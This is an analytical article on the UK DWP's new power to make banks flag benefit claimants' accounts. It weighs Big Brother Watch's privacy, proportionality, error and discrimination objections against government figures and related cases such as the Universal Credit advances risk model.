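The DWP first tries to identify the claimant in its own records. Officials then check what the person has already told the department about savings or travel, and decide whether to enquire further. The DWP aims to act promptly, "for example within one month". Acting can mean passing the case to the right team and making a first attempt to contact the claimant.

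The code rules out automatic decisions about entitlement based only on the bank's information. Officials must consider all the relevant information the department holds before they suspend a payment, change an award or use their powers to investigate a suspected offence.

The DWP will not tell people each time a bank reports them. It plans to explain the checks in general terms on its website, and if it contacts a claimant, it will say what information prompted the contact. Anyone else can ask the bank or the DWP for a copy of their data, but they may not know they have a reason to ask. Someone who is reported by a bank and then cleared by an official may never find out.

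Suppose a woman on Universal Credit has £1,900 in the current account that receives her payments and £17,400 in a savings account at the same bank. The savings include £14,000 from a type of compensation that officials must ignore under the benefit rules (a "disregard"). Only £5,300 counts, and because that is below £6,000, it does not reduce her payment.

The notice covers accounts with more than £16,000. The bank adds her two balances and reports her for having £19,300. Everything it sends is accurate, but a rule protecting her privacy bars it from sending transaction information, so it cannot include the entry that would clear her by showing that the £14,000 was compensation. The bank would send the same kind of record about a man with the same balances and no compensation, who would not be entitled to any Universal Credit.

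If she reported the compensation and an official recorded the disregard, the person who reviews the match should see it and may not need to contact her. If nobody recorded it, her file may show savings of £5,300 while the bank's figure is £19,300. Under the code, officials may use a large discrepancy like this to decide what to do next, and to them it would look the same as hidden savings. The DWP's duty to consider all the information it holds would be little help to her, because it would have no record of the disregard, so she would have to find the paperwork and explain.

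The match is still useful because it correctly identifies a claim worth asking about. The DWP also expects some enquiries to show that it has underpaid people, and it promises to correct this. The risk to the woman comes from what officials do before she answers.

### The first notice and a cancelled plan

On 27 October 2026 Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP when it had issued the first notice, which bank had received it and which benefits it covered. In its reply, which UK Parliament published on 2 November, the department refused to say. It argued that fraudsters could adapt their behaviour, and that publicity might harm the commercial interests of the few banks taking part. The first reason is a fair one for withholding the bank's name, because people could easily move their savings, but it is less convincing for withholding the benefits, since the Act allows only three.

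The DWP calls the present stage "test and learn". It is using a small number of banks to find out whether the indicators produce too many false positives, whether the data arrives securely and whether it has enough staff to deal with the matches. The test can already affect claimants, because the DWP will act on any incorrect payments it finds. It expects to cover nearly everyone who receives the three benefits at a later stage.

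A week later, Lynch reported for the Press Association that the Chancellor, John Healey, had dropped the plan to look at applicants' savings, so the government seemed to have abandoned the checks. Jeffery (2026), in *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*, attributed the plan to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, and described it as a way to stop anyone with over £16,000 in savings from collecting the benefit.

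The plan was probably a separate check on new applicants. The EVM finds only accounts that already receive one of the three benefits or are linked to one that does, so it could not show officials the savings of most people still applying. Reeves had also announced a measure that fits the description better. The Treasury's costings for the *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) include extra checks on "potential Universal Credit claimants", with more ways for claimants to verify their savings and self-employed income. The yearly savings in that entry total £760 million by 2029-30, while the projection for the EVM is £1.2 billion over five years, according to a question and answer that UK Parliament published. The different figures also suggest that the government counted them as two measures.

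Civil Service World's *Spring Statement* seems to have merged two announcements that the government made a day apart. It presented the check on applicants as part of the fraud bill, due to start in 2026, and then described the three benefits that the EVM covers. The Treasury's entry does not mention the bill, covers only Universal Credit and has a start date of 2025-26. The link between Healey's decision and the Spring Statement measure is an inference from who proposed the plan and whom it covered.

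The evidence that the EVM itself survived is firmer. On the day of Lynch's report, the DWP told Parliament that it was refining the process "before the measure is scaled further". The power is also part of an Act of Parliament, so Healey could not repeal it by dropping a plan from the budget.

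## The case against the bank powers, tested premise by premise

Big Brother Watch (2025) gave the bill committee a list of 29 objections to the bank power. A few concern parliamentary procedure or the cost to banks. Most of the others support one of five premises:

1. Searching the accounts of people nobody suspects differs in kind from investigating a suspect.
2. The intrusion is out of proportion to what it achieves.
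3. At this scale, errors will harm many innocent people.
4. The burden falls on people who are already disadvantaged.
5. The power will spread.

Most of the detail comes from the group's briefings, not from Silkie Carlo's own statements.

### Searching people nobody suspects

Carlo called the first version of the power "completely unprecedented" in a statement quoted by Big Issue. Some future ministers made similar criticisms. Stephen Timms, who became a DWP minister after the 2024 election, told the Commons in November 2023 that the clause allowed surveillance "where there is absolutely no suspicion at all".

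The government's main reply is that the DWP sees very little. Disability News Service reported a minister's assurance that the department was "not monitoring accounts". This is a good answer to the fear that officials will browse people's spending, but it does not address the bank's own search of accounts. In their legal opinion for Big Brother Watch, *Financial Surveillance Provisions Under the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (Matrix Chambers, 2024), the barristers Dan Squires KC and Aidan Wills explain that courts treat an automated search of private data as an interference with privacy even if no human looks at the data and nothing happens afterwards.

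The same opinion accepts that powers to search without suspicion are "not inherently incompatible" with human rights law, though they need tighter safeguards than targeted powers. So Carlo is right that the power differs in kind from investigating a suspect, but the difference only raises the standard the power has to meet.

Big Brother Watch also argues that the ban on sharing transactions is easy to get around, because the DWP can take a name from a match and then use its older power to demand that person's statements. Officials still need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence before using the older power, and under the code they should first consider all the information they already hold. But if a bank reports £19,300 and the claimant has declared £5,300, an official might well decide that the gap is reasonable grounds, in which case the ban may only delay the DWP's access to that claimant's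 transactions.

Bulk reporting by banks also predates the new power. Banks already tell HMRC how much interest they pay savers, and HMRC shares banking data with the DWP every year. Big Brother Watch cites this yearly sharing to argue that the new power is unnecessary, but the sharing also makes "completely unprecedented" hard to defend. A yearly interest figure, however, gives only a rough idea of savings and no information about travel, so the DWP does gain something from the new checks. The new checks also pick out customers who receive a benefit, whereas banks report interest for savers generally.

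### Whether the intrusion is proportionate

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference is proportionate and has a clear legal basis with adequate safeguards. Squires and Wills thought the DPDI clause was likely to breach Article 8, mainly because its safeguards were weak. They identified four basic problems.

| Problem with the DPDI clause | Position under the 2025 Act and its code | Solved? |
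|---|---|---|
| The grounds for a search were vague | Only three benefits are covered, but the DWP still chooses the indicators | Partly |
| The DWP could ask for almost any details of a matching account | The Act bans transaction and special category data | Largely |
| Nobody independent approved or reviewed the searches | An independent person reviews them each year, but a DWP civil servant approves them | Partly |
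| The DWP could search for honest mistakes, including its own | It still can | No |

Big Brother Watch concedes in its *Briefing on the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) that it cannot apply the opinion to the redrafted power, though it still finds the advice "instructive". That seems fair. The barristers compared bank data to phone and email records, which courts have generally let states search in bulk only to fight serious crime or protect national security. The comparison suited a clause that let the DWP ask for any "further information" it specified, but it suits the 2025 Act less well, because a balance above £16,000 reveals much less about a person than a list of everyone they have phoned. The objection to searching for honest mistakes still applies, although claimants benefit if the DWP finds their mistakes before the debt grows.

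The regulators' criticisms also date from the first version. According to Big Brother Watch's *briefing on benefits and financial mass surveillance powers in the DPDI Bill* (2024), the Information Commissioner did not then view the powers as proportionate. In its evidence on the 2025 bill, the group omits this from its case against the bank checks and keeps only the Commissioner's warning that the process could drift into automated decision-making.

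Proportionality also depends on what the checks achieve. Big Brother Watch puts the net gain at £133 million a year, subtracting costs of about £47 million a year (£420 million over nine years) from projected savings of £180 million a year (£900 million over five years). The net gain is less than 1.4% of the £9.7 billion overpaid in 2023-24.

The arithmetic is correct but understates what the power could save. The five-year figure includes the gradual rollout, and the DWP expects to save around £500 million a year once the checks are fully running. The £9.7 billion also includes losses that a bank search cannot find, such as undeclared earnings. In 2023-24, claimants' savings and time abroad accounted for £1.74 billion of overpayments across the three benefits. £500 million is equivalent to 29% of that and about 5% of all overpayments. A witness to the bill committee called it "a significant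 dent, but only a dent" (transcript published by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

There is little evidence that the checks will save this much. In 2017 the DWP tried the idea with one bank, which identified 549 accounts that received benefits and met criteria such as savings above the limit. The department judged half of them suitable for investigation and found fraud or error in 62% of the cases it investigated. That is about 170 accounts, or 31% of the original total. Big Brother Watch says the accounts came from suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering, so an ordinary search should find fraud or error less often. Helena Wood of Cifas, a fraud prevention body, told the committee that people now spread their money over many institutions and that she had not yet seen evidence that the checks would work.

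The group would prefer the DWP to make better use of its existing powers. One existing method is Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck Universal Credit claims and demand documents from claimants. Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026) puts the savings at £581 million from 1.15 million reviews since August 2022, or about £500 a review. A review is much more intrusive for the claimant than a bank search that finds nothing, so bank checks could reduce the total intrusion if they let the DWP review fewer people. However, the department plans to keep spending £300-400 million a year on the reviews, so for now claimants will face both.

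### Errors at scale

Big Brother Watch's best-known figure for errors is based on a hypothetical error rate. Its October 2025 briefing calculated that a 1% error rate across more than 10 million accounts would mean 100,000 wrong flags. Eight months earlier, it had used 20 million accounts and got 200,000. Neither figure is much use for estimating errors under the EVM, because a bank is unlikely to misread 1% of its balances. Most errors will involve balances that were read correctly but have an innocent explanation, and these can arise only in accounts that meet an indicator.

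The DWP's numbers give a better estimate. It expects to find between 50,000 and 100,000 overpayments a year. If 62% of investigations find one, as in the 2017 pilot, officials will also investigate roughly 30,000 to 60,000 correct claims a year. If they again set aside half the matches, the DWP will also receive details of 80,000 to 160,000 people it never investigates. The pilot was small and its accounts were unusual, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the group's 100,000 is about the right size, even though its method was poor.

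The group's largest set of real cases comes from Housing Benefit. A DWP model scored existing claims, and councils had to give each one it flagged a Full Case Review, rechecking the whole claim and demanding bank statements, payslips and proof of rent. A pilot had found overpayments in 68% of high-risk claims. Once the scheme was running, only 34% of reviews changed a payment.

Published figures imply about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate of 32%, 184,000 of them would have found nothing. In practice 66% found nothing, affecting about 380,000 people. Big Brother Watch gives a lower total of 200,000 people wrongly put under suspicion, which would fit about 300,000 reviews. The totals differ, but on either one about two reviews in three were unnecessary.

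These reviews could seriously harm claimants. Councils suspended payments when people did not comply or could not produce the evidence. The group cites a case, reported by The Independent, in which a council wrongly stopped a woman's Housing Benefit and then threatened to evict her.

This is indirect evidence about the bank checks, because the model's predictions worked much worse in general use than in the pilot, whereas a balance of £17,000 is over the limit in any year. But under either system, people who are flagged have to prove that their claim is correct while their payments may be at risk. The Housing Benefit results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on a DWP pilot's success rate.

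Carlo's comparison with Horizon has similar limits. Unlike the Post Office's branch managers, a claimant can check the figure against a bank statement, and a match leads to an enquiry before any prosecution. Big Brother Watch is right that courts still presume computers work correctly unless the defendant produces evidence that they do not. But that presumption matters less here because bank balances are usually correct.

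Carer's Allowance is a closer comparison. Guidance that the DWP issued in 2015 gave staff no discretion to average carers' fluctuating earnings, although the law allowed it. Over ten years officials wrongly recorded about 26,000 carers as overpaid, and the department now has to review 200,000 cases to find them. The fault lay in the guidance rather than in any software. Bad guidance on compensation payments or social care accounts could likewise lead officials to record people as overpaid when they weren't, even if banks report their balances accurately.

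The code's duty to consider all the relevant information helps only if officials have time to carry it out. The government's impact assessment acknowledges that the DWP may have to slow its requests to banks to manage the volume, which would be sensible. But Western, the DWP minister, told the bill committee that he hoped new technology and data sharing would gradually reduce the number of fraud staff.

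### Who carries the burden

Squires and Wills thought the search inside the bank would affect all groups of customers about equally. The effect becomes unequal when the bank passes details to the DWP, because disabled people, people of colour, women and older people are more likely to receive benefits. Under Article 14 of the Convention, a measure that affects one group more than others is discriminatory only if it lacks a reasonable justification. The barristers thought a reasonable justification would be hard to show for a search aimed at mistakes.

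Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), shared some of these concerns. In *Financial monitoring, biometrics and surveillance* (2024), it called the need for the power "unclear" and warned that officials could misinterpret people's spending and cut their benefits. Big Brother Watch reports that the commission also asked Parliament to reject the clause, citing a significant risk that it breached Articles 8 and 14. The ban on transaction data addresses the worry about spending but doesn't change who gets checked.

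Any check on benefits will fall on people who receive them. In opposition, before she became a DWP minister, Maeve Sherlock said it is "in the nature of social security" that benefits often involve protected characteristics. The group quotes her in support, but her remark can also be used to defend the power. It is harder to explain why benefits get this treatment and tax does not. According to the opinion, HMRC had no known power to search bank accounts in bulk for unpaid tax, although the tax gap for income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax was £12.7 billion in 2021-22.

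Labour's changes made this objection stronger, because the search now covers fewer people but they are poorer on average. The first version covered about 40% of the population, while the 2025 Act covers the 9.4 million people on its three benefits.

The group also fears that private landlords will refuse tenants on benefits if receiving rent directly from the DWP exposes the landlords' own accounts. In a government survey, about 109,000 renting households said a landlord had turned them down in the past year because they were on benefits. The code's protections for landlords reduce the risk, but landlords may not know about them.

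Big Brother Watch cites a different tool as evidence of how the DWP handles unequal effects. This tool scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are paid to people waiting for their first full payment. The table gives results for 2024-25 from the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). A figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group, and a flag counts as correct if the official who reviewed the request refused it.

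| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16-24 | Aged 35-44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45-54 | Aged 35-44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55-65 | Aged 35-44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so that figure is weak evidence.

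The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often, and those flags were correct much less often. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those on UK nationals, but the model flagged non-UK nationals so much more often that more than twice the share of honest applicants faced an unnecessary check.

The DWP's test is odd because it treats a result as good if both figures move in the same direction. Couples pass because the model flagged them slightly less often than single people, even though their flags were right only about a quarter as often. The department accepted that the results for older people and non-UK nationals needed work and promised to retrain the model, but still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". Age was the only protected characteristic it could test, because too few of the flagged applicants had answered its equality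 questions. So nobody outside the DWP can tell from these results whether the model is biased by ethnicity or sex.

In July 2025, Big Brother Watch published *Suspicion by Design*, with Jake Hurfurt as lead author. The group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* summarises the report's findings that the advances model profiles around a million people a year and that models in development could also discriminate. The DWP went to court to keep the advances model's data risks secret. The group wants the DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

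The department told Computer Weekly, for *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*, that its staff make all decisions about entitlement and payment. For advances this is a fairly strong safeguard. Officials receive a mix of high-risk requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones without being told which are which. People whom the model flagged and an official then approved typically waited one extra day. Officials who receive a bank match have no such protection against bias, because they can see from the match what is supposed to be wrong. And human review can correct an unfair flag only after the person has been through the check.

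A later inquiry by the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, favoured the DWP. The authority closed its case in August 2026 with *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). After seeing classified material, it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Something else in the data must then account for the 2.27, which raises the same concern about proxies as the councils' postcodes did. The authority also noted that the DWP had published a transparency record for the model, so the complaint that the department refuses to publish such records no longer applies to this model.

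The benefits are modest. The DWP found the model 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud. But in a letter to MPs, the department's top civil servant put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

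### Whether the power will spread

The 2025 Act answers this objection better than the others, because ministers need Parliament's approval to add a benefit. But this protection is weak, since Parliament normally cannot amend regulations and rarely rejects them. The DWP says in its factsheet that the power will "initially" focus on the three benefits with the highest rates of incorrect payment, which leaves room for adding others later.

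The searches could also widen without a vote, because the DWP sets the indicators. In the Lords, Claire Fox proposed making the department publish them. Sherlock, by then a minister, refused, saying publication could help fraudsters avoid the checks. Big Brother Watch replied that the indicators only reflect eligibility rules that are already public. That is true of the £16,000 limit, but not of the exact threshold in a notice, which the DWP may set higher or lower. The department could publish the type of indicator and keep the number secret. This would show whether the searches were widening, and it wouldn't help fraudsters much.

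The Public Accounts Committee said in a report on 11 February 2026 that the DWP had not fully set out how it would use its new powers in a way that supports public trust, according to LBC's *DWP’s new bank account checking powers ‘must have risk of over-reach mitigated’*. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wanted the risk of over-reach dealt with "right from the outset" and pointed to the wronged carers as an example of what badly used powers can do. The DWP replied that the powers had "numerous safeguards" and independent oversight.

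The committee does not side with Big Brother Watch on the principle, since it also wants the DWP to use more data from other departments. It asked the DWP to report every year how often it has used the new powers and with what effect. Beyond the Vote (2026) records that when the committee wrote to the department again in May, it pressed for more on the overpayment target, staff mistakes and data sharing, but did not raise the bank powers. The bank checks started too late to appear in the last accounts, so the accounts for the year to March 2027 will be the first that can include figures on them.
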